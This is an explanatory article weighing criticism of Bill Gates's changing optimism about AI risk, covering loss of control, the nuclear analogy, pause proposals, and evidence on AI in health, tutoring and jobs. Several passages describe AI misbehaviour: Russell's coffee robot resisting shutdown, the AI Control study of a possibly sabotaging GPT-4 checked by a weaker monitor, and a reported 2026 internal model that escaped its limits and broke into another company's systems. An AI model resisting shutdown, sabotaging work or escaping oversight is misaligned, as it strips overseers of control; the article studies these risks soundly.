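# Criticism of Bill Gates's Optimism About AI

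## What Gates claimed, and how the claim changed

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and now works full-time in philanthropy, chiefly through the Gates Foundation. He has also been one of the best-known optimists about artificial intelligence (AI). In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, published on 11 July 2023, he argued that AI brings real dangers but that society can control them, as it did with earlier technologies. He has also forecast for years that AI will bring large gains in health, education and working life.

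Two groups of critics object to Gates's optimism. Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that preventing this should come first. They think Gates played down the worst outcomes, especially loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Skeptics doubt that AI will do what its promoters forecast, or that the public will share in the gains, and some point to Gates's ties to Microsoft. Gates's position has also changed, so whether a criticism still applies to him depends on when he made the statements it addresses. In August 2026 he warned that the world has no plan for AI, and in December 2026 he asked the US Congress to regulate it.

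### The argument of July 2023

The essay works through the worries Gates said he heard most often. TIME counted five: deepfakes (convincing fake audio and video) and misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or made-up answers, and students who never learn to write. Gates's answers to them rest on four premises:

1. **Earlier technologies brought dangers that society learned to control.** Soon after the first cars came the first car crash, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards and driving licenses instead of a ban.
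2. **AI can help solve the problems AI causes.** The software that helps a criminal find a security flaw can help a company find and fix it first.
3. **Laws can adapt.** Lawmakers reworked the rules on fraud for the internet, and Gates expected them to revise old laws and write new ones for AI.
4. **Questions about superintelligence should not crowd out present risks.** Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks; Gates called it "super AI".

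The argument most important to Gates's case is the one from precedent, which reasons from cars, computers and nuclear weapons to AI. He closed the essay by writing that the best reason to expect success is "that we have done it before". His boldest precedent was nuclear weapons. He wrote that the nonproliferation regime, despite its faults, prevented the all-out war his generation feared.

The other premises fill in how control would work, and the support varies a good deal from one risk to another:

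| Risk in the 2023 essay | Precedent | How AI would help | Law or institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Email users learned to spot scams | Software that detects fakes | Clear rules on legal uses and on labels |
| Cyberattacks | Nuclear nonproliferation | Tools that find flaws before criminals do | A global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Lost jobs | Word processors and the PC | None offered | Retraining and support from governments and businesses |
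| Made-up answers and bias | None offered | Models that learn to tell fact from fiction and to correct for bias | None offered |
| Students who stop learning to write | Calculators in math class | AI drafts for students to fact-check | None offered |

Gates offered all three kinds of support only for deepfakes and cyberattacks. For jobs, where his views later changed a great deal, he relied on precedent and public policy and offered no way for AI to repair the damage.

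Because Gates thought AI could remedy the problems it created, he also opposed the temporary halt on new AI that some people were then proposing. He argued that cybercriminals would not stop making new tools, so defenders had to keep pace.

The premise about superintelligence limits what the essay covers. Gates said he was not dealing with AI that can learn any subject or task, which might arrive in a decade or a century. He asked what would happen if such a system set its own goals, what would happen if those goals conflicted with humanity's, and whether anyone should build it at all. But he wrote that thought about these risks "should not come at the expense of the more immediate ones". Fortune (2023) described him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity, which goes further than the essay, where he leaves those fears unanswered. Still, the essay's title refers to "the risks of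 AI" without any such limit, and a reader could easily take the reassurance to cover all of them.

### Three things "manageable" can mean

The word "manageable" hides an ambiguity, and Gates slid between its meanings.

Gates's claim can mean that people could control AI's risks in principle, because some workable mix of engineering, law and habit exists. He defended this version when he wrote that history shows "it's possible to solve the challenges created by new technologies". Safety advocates dispute even this claim for AI.

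It can also mean that people will control the risks in practice. For that, governments and companies have to find the right mix and adopt it in time. According to the essay, this requires governments to build up expertise, businesses to handle retraining well, and everyone to "move fast".

It can also mean that the remaining harm will be tolerable. Gates said "we won't be helpless" against deepfakes, but he did not promise "perfect success". He also said that people ended up better off with cars and the internet, despite a lot of turbulence.

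An invented example shows the difference between the chance that a risk can be controlled and the chance that it will be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that control is possible, and an 80% chance that, if it is possible, institutions act in time. The chance that people actually control the risk is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Someone could honestly say there is a 90% chance that the risk can be controlled while expecting a 28% chance of failure. Of those 28 percentage points, 10 come from control being impossible and 18 from institutions failing to act in time.

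Whether a 28% chance of failure is tolerable depends on what failure would mean. Most people would accept that risk if failure meant another wave of scam emails, but very few would if it meant permanent loss of control.

### From 2015 to December 2026

Gates had worried about superintelligence in public long before the 2023 essay. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) dates the remark to a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, where a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes his full answer, in which he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and the worry to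 come a few decades later. He also said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

By March 2023 Gates had watched a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly on an advanced high-school biology exam. He thought it was the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that replaced typed commands. Yet he wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* that the possibility of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today than it was before" the recent advances, because none of them had brought superintelligence substantially closer. He said AI still could not set its own goals or control the physical world, but that superintelligent AI was coming and the questions about its goals would grow more pressing.

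Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates to 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

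The "manageable" essay came out in July, six weeks after the statement, and did not mention it. TIME read Gates's signature on the statement as a sign that he might still take the long-term risks seriously. That seems fair, since a person can consider the risk of extinction a global priority and still write an essay about deepfakes. But someone who read only the essay would not have guessed that Gates had signed the statement.

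In his annual letter of 9 January 2026, headed "Optimism with Footnotes" and reproduced in Pringle (2026), *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, Gates now wrote that there is "no upper limit on how intelligent AIs will get" and that he did not expect progress to level off below human ability. He named two big challenges for the coming decade: use of AI by bad actors, especially to design a biological weapon, and disruption of the job market. He did not include loss of control. He said he remained an optimist partly because of people's "ability to anticipate problems and prepare for them".

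Gates withdrew that part of his claim in August 2026. On 26 August, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) called for a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes him as saying, "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course.

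Gates grouped the dangers into three categories. He said that many jobs will disappear for good, and that AI will help people, and perhaps AI systems themselves, do more harm. He also said that AI companions (chatbots people use for company) could stunt children's development and replace human relationships.

Gates discusses loss of control under the heading about harm. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* quotes him as writing that, as models grow more powerful, "they could begin to act against our interests and we could lose ...". GeekWire reported that he had previously expected this to be a distant problem. This was a real change from 2023, though he gave the subject only a few sentences and promised to return to it.

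The essay made three proposals, which an abridged version, Gates, in *Guest essay*, sets out along with the reasoning:

- **New institutions.** Gates's highest priority was a framework for AI within countries and between them. The international body would borrow from nuclear inspections and aviation rules.
- **Human Reserved.** This is his name for work to be kept for people even where machines could do it, either because the workers could not easily change jobs or because the task ought to be human, like telling a patient about an incurable disease. The longer extracts in Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, include his admission that he does not yet know who should decide, or by what criteria.
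- **A token tax.** This is a tax on AI use, counted in tokens, the small units of text that models process and companies bill for. Gates wanted one on robots too. An employer now pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot as a business expense, which nudges companies toward machines.

In a New York Times interview, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), Gates gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, recent progress had far exceeded his expectations. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code shocked him because programming is the subject he knows best. Second, the industry had carried on regardless after passing milestones that it once said would call for more caution.

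The letter to Congress followed on 4 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists its seven steps for the first 100 days of the new session. In outline, Gates asks that:

1. lawmakers and their staff use AI in their own work;
2. Congress fund trials of AI in public services, with people still on hand to help;
3. a single office in the executive branch direct AI policy across agencies;
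4. the government track the job market better, begin retraining now and change tax rules to favor employment;
5. developers share safety evaluations before they release their most advanced models and report incidents, under regulators with real powers;
6. federal standards, including age checks, govern AI companions for minors;
7. the country strengthen its cyber and biological defenses and build an AI-based early warning system.

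Some of the details are stricter than the headings suggest. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that Gates would ban developers from releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) reports his argument that Congress should act on jobs now, while AI's effect on them is still modest, because it will be too late once the losses are heavy.

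Gates's sharpest reversal concerns the comparison between AI and the personal computer. In July 2023 he wrote of AI's impact on work that "it certainly will be as big as the introduction of the PC", though less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, from December 2026, he wrote of the idea that AI will affect society as PCs and the internet did: "That analogy is totally misleading." The earlier sentence is about jobs and the later one about society as a whole, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But in 2023 Gates used the comparison to show that workers and employers would adapt, as they had before. In the letter he presents it as an argument that lawmakers "may have heard", though he had made a version of it himself.

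Gates dropped the comparison mostly because of speed. In *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, the Italian edition of the August essay, Gates (2026) recalls that the PC took twenty years to change work significantly because developers had to write the software, prices had to fall and people had to learn the tools. AI runs on devices people already own and responds to ordinary language. It can also substitute for human thinking, so he no longer assumes that enough new jobs will appear for those who lose theirs.

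Gates remained optimistic about what AI can do. In August he still expected it to improve diagnoses in small hospitals and give poor farmers better advice than the richest farmers get today. Two of the seven steps are for the government to use more AI. He had also called for regulation before, suggesting a global agency in 2023. But he stopped assuming that institutions would act in time, and he no longer wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. In 2023 he had argued against even a temporary halt. By August 2026, Axios reported, he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect to see one.

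## The safety objection: past success does not show that AI can be controlled

People learned to control cars and computers by making mistakes and fixing them. Safety advocates object to the "manageable" claim mainly because they doubt that advanced AI will allow this. Few of them have published replies that name Gates. The best-known rebuke came from Elon Musk, who wrote that Gates's understanding of AI "was limited. Still is." *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reported that Musk was responding to an earlier Gates essay. The remark is a jibe without an argument. The serious objections come from people writing about AI in general, some of them years before Gates's essay.

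### Learning from accidents

Gates's favorite example was the car. In 2023 he likened the current stage of AI to "those uncertain times before speed limits and seat belts". Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and US federal rules did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. A great many people died in crashes during those sixty years. But no single crash could stop the survivors from making new rules, so engineers and lawmakers could study the crashes and slowly improve the rules.

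The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for dangers that might end humanity or permanently cripple it, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the point to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that people must get a dangerously capable system right on the "first critical try".

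A long record of success with other technologies may not show that AI can be controlled. Suppose that people need ten serious failures to learn how to control a technology, and that each failure has a probability *q* of being unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all ten is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. For cars, *q* is practically zero, so the chance is practically 100%. If *q* were 5%, the chance would be about 60%. These numbers are invented, but in general, success with technologies whose *q* was practically zero provides almost no evidence about the *q* of AI, which is the number in dispute.

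Cars and PCs also had no goals of their own, so they did not try to avoid repair. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why a machine with a goal could be different, using the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot needs no survival instinct to have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

The way Gates described AI in 2023 gave little reason for this worry. He said the common models were very sophisticated versions of the code that predicts the next word in an email, and he called the AI of the time "purpose-built". That was a fair enough description of how a chatbot produces text, but it fits less well with the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks on their own.

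A reasonable reply to this objection is that AI has already failed in many small ways that people survived, and that developers learn from those failures. If dangerous behavior shows up in weak systems before strong ones, then AI resembles cars more than Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. This reply depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and Gates has become less sure that they do. He told GeekWire about a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt thinks developers understand their models less and less as the models become more capable. If he is right, warning signs will be harder to read in the systems where they matter most.

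By December 2026, Gates had given up much of his argument from precedent. In his letter to Congress, he wrote that "AI is unlike any other tool humans have ever invented" and that there is no limit to how much better it can become. It is hard to believe both claims and still treat the history of the PC as the best reason for confidence.

Gates has abandoned the view that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, but one of his critics now defends it. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance and does not argue from the safety advocates' position, answered his August essay the day after he published it. In *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026), she objected to the idea that "this time is really different" and pointed to a European Central Bank researcher who is studying whether generative AI marks a real break with the internet. According to Bryson, there is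 no evidence so far that it does. But that is a question about economics, and a technology could raise productivity at an ordinary pace and still be hard to correct once it goes wrong.

### Bombs and files

The nuclear precedent fits the safety objection better than the car does, because a single failure with nuclear weapons, as with AI, could leave no chance to try again. But Gates gave the nonproliferation regime too much credit when he said it prevented the all-out war his generation feared. The war people feared was between the United States and the Soviet Union, and both had large arsenals before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty helped limit how many other countries got the bomb, but it cannot explain most of the restraint between two countries that already had it.

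Deterrence and luck each explain some of that restraint. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A success that depended partly on one officer's judgment is a shaky basis for a forecast. There is also a selection effect, because few people would now be writing about how well humanity handles dangerous technology if a nuclear war had happened.

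Nuclear bombs differ from AI in practice because they need scarce material. A country that wants one must obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency try to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and a developer who publishes it cannot take it back.

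Inspectors could count chips instead. Training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, in data centers that are expensive and hard to hide. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, builds on this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), his general case against superintelligence. He proposes legal caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. His proposal supports part of the nuclear comparison, since governments might be able to police the training of frontier models much as they police uranium enrichment. The caps help far less once copies of a model are in circulation, and better methods may let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips.

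Gates seems to have noticed the copying problem by 2026. He told GeekWire that any monitoring rule would have to stop a company from copying its model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. His proposed ban on releasing powerful models with removable safeguards has the same purpose. He still wants an international body, and he now also cites the treaties that protect the ozone layer as an example. Those treaties are arguably a better precedent than nuclear weapons, because governments agreed to restrict a profitable product before the worst damage occurred. But unlike the chemicals those treaties restricted, a more capable AI has no obvious substitute.

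### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Gates's second argument in 2023 was that AI can help repair the damage AI does. He developed it most fully for cyberattacks, where security teams could use AI to find flaws before criminals do. Criminals can use the same tools, so the outcome depends on each side's other advantages. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all and then persuade everyone to install the fixes. However, defenders can read their own source code, and a single fix can protect millions of users.

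Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen.

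That last finding supports Gates if "manageable" means that control is possible, but much less if it means that people will exercise that control. Security experts have recommended good practice for decades, and plenty of organizations still do not follow it. Cheaper attacks also make it worthwhile to target small hospitals and town councils that attackers used to ignore. Gates no longer sounds confident about this. Fried reports that Gates expects significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years and hopes they will get the United States to "wake up".

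Bryson is more hopeful about defense than Gates now is. She agrees with him about crime and cybersecurity, and raises physical threats such as drone warfare. But she thinks good governance and adequate taxes could keep defenders ahead in the arms race, partly by using AI. Gates made essentially the same argument in 2023, but without the conditions of good governance and adequate taxes, which are hard to meet.

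Defense is harder in biology than in software, where a company can send a patch to every customer overnight. Against a new disease, people have to develop, manufacture and administer a vaccine while the disease keeps spreading. AI may greatly speed up the laboratory work, but manufacturing and vaccination could still be slow.

Using AI to guard against loss of control is difficult because the AI that is supposed to help might itself be what has gone wrong. Safety researchers do not treat this as hopeless. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways to get useful work from a model that might be trying to sabotage it. They had GPT-4 write code and treated it as untrustworthy. They used GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted, to check the code for hidden flaws, and assumed that people would have a small amount of time to inspect suspicious cases. Their best methods caught far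 more sabotage than simple checks did while keeping most of GPT-4's usefulness.

Experiments therefore give some support to Gates's idea even here. A weak model may be able to check the work of a somewhat stronger one, but nobody should assume that it could check a model far more capable than both the checker and the people reading the checker's reports.

### The risk the 2023 essay left out

Gates set superintelligence aside in a single short passage. Safety advocates consider this the decisive omission, because the worst outcome they fear is also the one that people could never reverse. His essay could be right about deepfakes, homework and hallucinations without showing that the risks of AI, taken together, are manageable.

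Gates knew about this objection even though he left it out. *GatesNotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from his March 2023 essay naming three books that had shaped his thinking. Two of them, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, deal at length with the danger of losing control to machines. The third was *A Thousand Brains* by Jeff Hawkins. Gates added that he did not agree with everything in the books, and that their authors did not agree with one another.

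His defenders can also point out that he had signed the extinction statement only weeks before the July essay. They can fairly add that a writer may choose his subject. In Gates's example, someone gets a call from a voice that sounds like their child saying they have been kidnapped. That person has a real problem today, even if a larger one may follow, and governments have some idea of what to do about it.

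The defense works for Gates's choice of topic, but less well for his remark that thought about long-term risks should not come "at the expense of" immediate ones. The remark assumes that the two compete, and often they do not. Rules that require developers to test their models before release and report serious incidents can catch both a model that helps a bioterrorist and one that deceives its makers. Gates also allowed that AI able to learn any subject or task might be a decade away, but sixty years passed between the Model T and compulsory seat belts. If society waits until the danger is present to think about the rules, it may have very little time to write them.

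### Who would have to pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed early, but Gates opposed the idea. In Reuters' *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023), he said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and he wondered whether every country would agree to stop. In his July essay he argued that a pause would not stop cybercriminals or people who wanted AI's help with nuclear weapons or bioterror, which implies that it would restrain responsible developers while others caught up.

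The safety reply is that the signatories proposed something else, a public pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key actors. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. The pause would also have covered only the training of the most powerful new systems. A criminal gang could not have trained a successor to GPT-4 in 2023, and security teams could have kept building defenses with the models they already had. Yudkowsky thought the signatories asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries.

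Gates's point about cybercriminals failed, but his doubt about whether every country would agree to a pause was a valid objection. A pause would answer it only if every country took part. A rival country that kept training AI systems in secret could gain the advantage Gates feared, and the signatories did not explain in detail how anyone would detect it.

By August 2026 Gates had gone from opposing a slowdown to favoring one in principle, but he still doubted that it could be done. He wrote that he "would likely support" a credible plan for a global slowdown, as Axios reports, but he did not expect one. The education writer Stephen Downes was unimpressed by headlines about the slowdown remark, which he called "just an offhand comment near the beginning of the article". That seems right as a description of the essay, and Gates commits himself to very little by conditionally endorsing a plan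 that nobody has written.

Still, Gates has a plausible explanation for why the plan is missing. He told GeekWire that most people in the industry say they might slow down if everybody else did. Each company may prefer that they all slow down, but each fears being the only one to do so, so they all carry on. A promise from one company does not change this, which is why Gates wants governments to step in. As an alternative to waiting for a global plan, Bryson proposed charging corporations "a fortune" if they fail to make their products governable, maintainable and safe to use. The government of a single large market could do that without a treaty, but it would have to act before an irreversible accident to help prevent one.

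The companies became a little more cautious in the autumn. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Fried reports that Gates's letter to Congress endorsed recent proposals from all three men.

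A delay by one company alone appears to have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that a delay by Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate lends some support to both Gates's earlier worry about pausing only one group and safety advocates' insistence that a pause must cover everyone. By then, others were asking for much more than Gates was. Fried notes that in the same week as Gates's letter, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called for companies to immediately stop building and releasing potentially catastrophic AI, at least temporarily.

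### The concession of August 2026

Gates made his largest concession to the safety case in an interview with GeekWire. He said he used to think of losing control of AI as something to worry about "many years from now", but is no longer convinced of this. He again cited Greenblatt, who had said that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against their creators. Gates asked, "I mean, what kind of risk have we chosen to run here?"

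He also spelled out which milestones he accuses the industry of ignoring. He listed five points at which people in AI used to say they would stop and think hard:

- AI makes it easier to build a bioweapon.
- AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack.
- People become emotionally dependent on machines.
- AI wipes out large numbers of jobs.
- People lose control of AI.

Gates said the industry was "in the process of crossing every single one" of these warning thresholds. The claim is vague because he did not say where the thresholds are. "In the process of crossing" could describe a model that gives a novice slightly better advice about viruses or one that can walk the novice through an attack. But he was right that a warning threshold is useless if nobody acts when it is reached.

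Gates made the same complaint about government. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but bars officials from turning the program into a licensing or preclearance requirement. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," Gates said. He wanted to know what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it.

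His own example was AI that can design new molecules, which might help someone engineer a disease. He wants mandatory monitoring of every such model, including the free ones. In September, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026), he said that AI needs safeguards beyond self-regulation and called on Congress to pass legislation. In the December letter, this became a request that developers share safety evaluations before release and that regulators be able to enforce restrictions. In 2023 he had wanted companies to work "safely and responsibly" and governments to make informed laws, but he had not said that anyone should be able to block a model.

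Safety advocates have reason to welcome this and to want more. Loss of control was not one of the August essay's three headline risks. Gates put it under the heading about harm, where most of the remedies concern bad users. Governments can prosecute criminals and companies can cut off customers' access, but neither step helps when the model itself is the problem and its makers have not noticed. Stan's table of the letter's seven steps has no separate entry for loss of control either, and the closest is the step on evaluations and incident reports.

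Evaluations before release also leave a gap, because a company can run a model internally for months before selling it. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model escaped its limits and broke into another company's systems. A rule that applies only from release would come too late for a case like that. Gates's question to the White House also applies to his own plan. He has not said what evidence of a model acting against its makers should stop them from training it further, or who would have the power to make them stop.

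## Doubts about the forecasts for health, education and jobs

In early 2025, Gates told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that AI would make great medical advice and tutoring free and commonplace over the next decade. When Fallon asked whether the world would still need people, Gates said, "Not for most things." Eric Hal Schwartz responded in TechRadar's *Why Bill Gates is wrong about AI* that it was a little absurd to expect AI to replace most human roles that soon.

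Some critics of such forecasts doubt that AI will do the work well enough. Others think it may, but expect the gains to go to the people who own it. These doubts need different evidence, because a trial in a clinic can test whether AI prevents mistakes but not who will receive the gains.

### Medical advice

Schwartz doubted AI's abilities partly because developers were running out of good text to train on, so he thought progress might level off. Instead, models improved a great deal in 2025 and 2026. He also argued that many people will want a human being for parts of medicine and teaching, such as making a patient in pain feel heard or winning the trust of a bored teenager, even if a machine is just as competent. He would welcome a very precise surgical robot, but only with a human surgeon watching.

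This objection matters most to patients who already have a doctor. Schwartz agreed with Gates that AI could help in places with too few doctors, and the Gates Foundation has directed much of its AI spending to such places. An early round of grants gave nearly 50 projects up to $100,000 each, $5 million in all, according to the foundation's *A scientist uses AI to give Africans control of their health*. In a BMJ Global Health editorial, *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative*, Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023) warned that pushing these tools into fragile and fragmented health systems could do more harm than good. This worry is reasonable because a clinic with one overworked nurse may have nobody to catch the software's mistakes.

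*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) has since provided some evidence from 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them when something looked wrong. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. However, the researchers found no significant difference in how many patients later felt better. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

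Clinicians made every decision in the study, so it tested AI as an aid to clinicians. It does not directly support the forecast that patients could manage without them.

The Gates Foundation itself treats it as an open question which AI health tools work. In February 2026 it joined the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome in a $60 million program to evaluate such tools in poorer countries, according to its announcement, *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). The first round is for tools that support decisions in primary and community care. But the foundation is not waiting for the results. Devex's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* reports that the foundation and OpenAI have committed up to $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Having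 the evaluations first would be more reassuring, but waiting also harms patients who have no doctor.

### Tutoring

In April 2023 Gates told an education technology conference in San Diego that AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could". The press reported that he expected chatbots to help children learn to read and improve their writing within 18 months, or by about October 2024. The education historian Diane Ravitch mocked the forecast in a blog post, saying that none of his education predictions and initiatives had succeeded (Ravitch 2023). But she said he had predicted that AI would teach reading and writing better and more cheaply than a person, which goes further than the news report she quoted.

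Gates was more careful on stage than the headlines suggested. He said that nobody had built the personal tutor yet, that AI would not immediately help with motivation, and that over-optimism about technology in education "is constant". GeekWire reported that he also warned investors to expect far more failures than successes at first, as with the internet companies of 1999 to 2001.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study by De Simone and colleagues, describes a trial held in Nigeria before the 18 months were up. Researchers randomly selected secondary-school students for six weeks of after-school English classes with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Those students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Teachers guided the sessions, so this trial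 also measured AI assisting professionals. The comparison group had no extra classes, so some of the gain may have come from the added hours. Because the students were teenagers, the trial did not test whether a chatbot can teach a small child to read.

AI can also do the work a student needs to do to learn. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, its users did 17% worse than students who had practiced without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users' exam scores were about the same as those of students who had practiced without AI.

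Gates now has the same worry. In an August essay quoted in *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026), he wrote that AI could "lead to many people learning less". He recommended tutors that explain new ideas freely but withhold the answer when checking whether the student has understood. Such tutors would be close to the version with hints, which avoided the harm in Turkey but did not improve exam results. Fried reports that Gates went further in his December letter and asked Congress to consider reserving some jobs for people, including teaching, which is hard to reconcile with his "Not for most things".

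Even a good AI tutor might not help the students who need it most. Ravitch expected that "someone will make money" from AI tutoring, while Gates expected it to be "a leveler", because most families cannot afford a human tutor. But Gates also told the San Diego audience that free online math practice had at first mainly helped people like him, because very few students kept at it. A free AI tutor could likewise widen the gap between keen and discouraged students, even if no company profited from it.

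### Jobs

Gates changed his forecast for work more than his forecasts for health and education. In March 2023 he expected AI to help people in sales, service and document handling "do this work more efficiently". That July he predicted "a bumpy transition" but said society could reduce the disruption. Later that year he told the comedian Trevor Noah that a society where people worked three days a week would probably be fine, and in 2025 he wondered aloud to Fallon about a work week of two or three days.

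By August 2026, Gates was naming sales and customer support among the first jobs that AI would hit. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of his August essay, he wrote that many jobs "will disappear forever". He expected robots to begin competing for some construction and hospitality work by 2030. In another passage, which Thurrott's *Bill Gates Issues a Strident Warning About AI* quotes, he predicted that AI would hit law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing within about a decade. Without the right policies, he wrote, "there will be far fewer" jobs than today. In his New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also published, he said that AI would spread across the economy, so one industry would have little room to absorb workers let go by another.

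Gates acknowledged that job losses so far are modest. He cited a significant fall in employment among young workers in vulnerable jobs, but not among their older colleagues. His source appears to be *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper used payroll records from ADP and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for changes at individual firms, while experienced workers' employment held steady.

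*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updated the research two weeks before Gates's essay. On a simpler measure, the gap had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of the gap came from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of the jobs had disappeared.

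The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In favor of that explanation, the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrinks once they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than firing more of them, so the harm would be easy to miss in news about layoffs.

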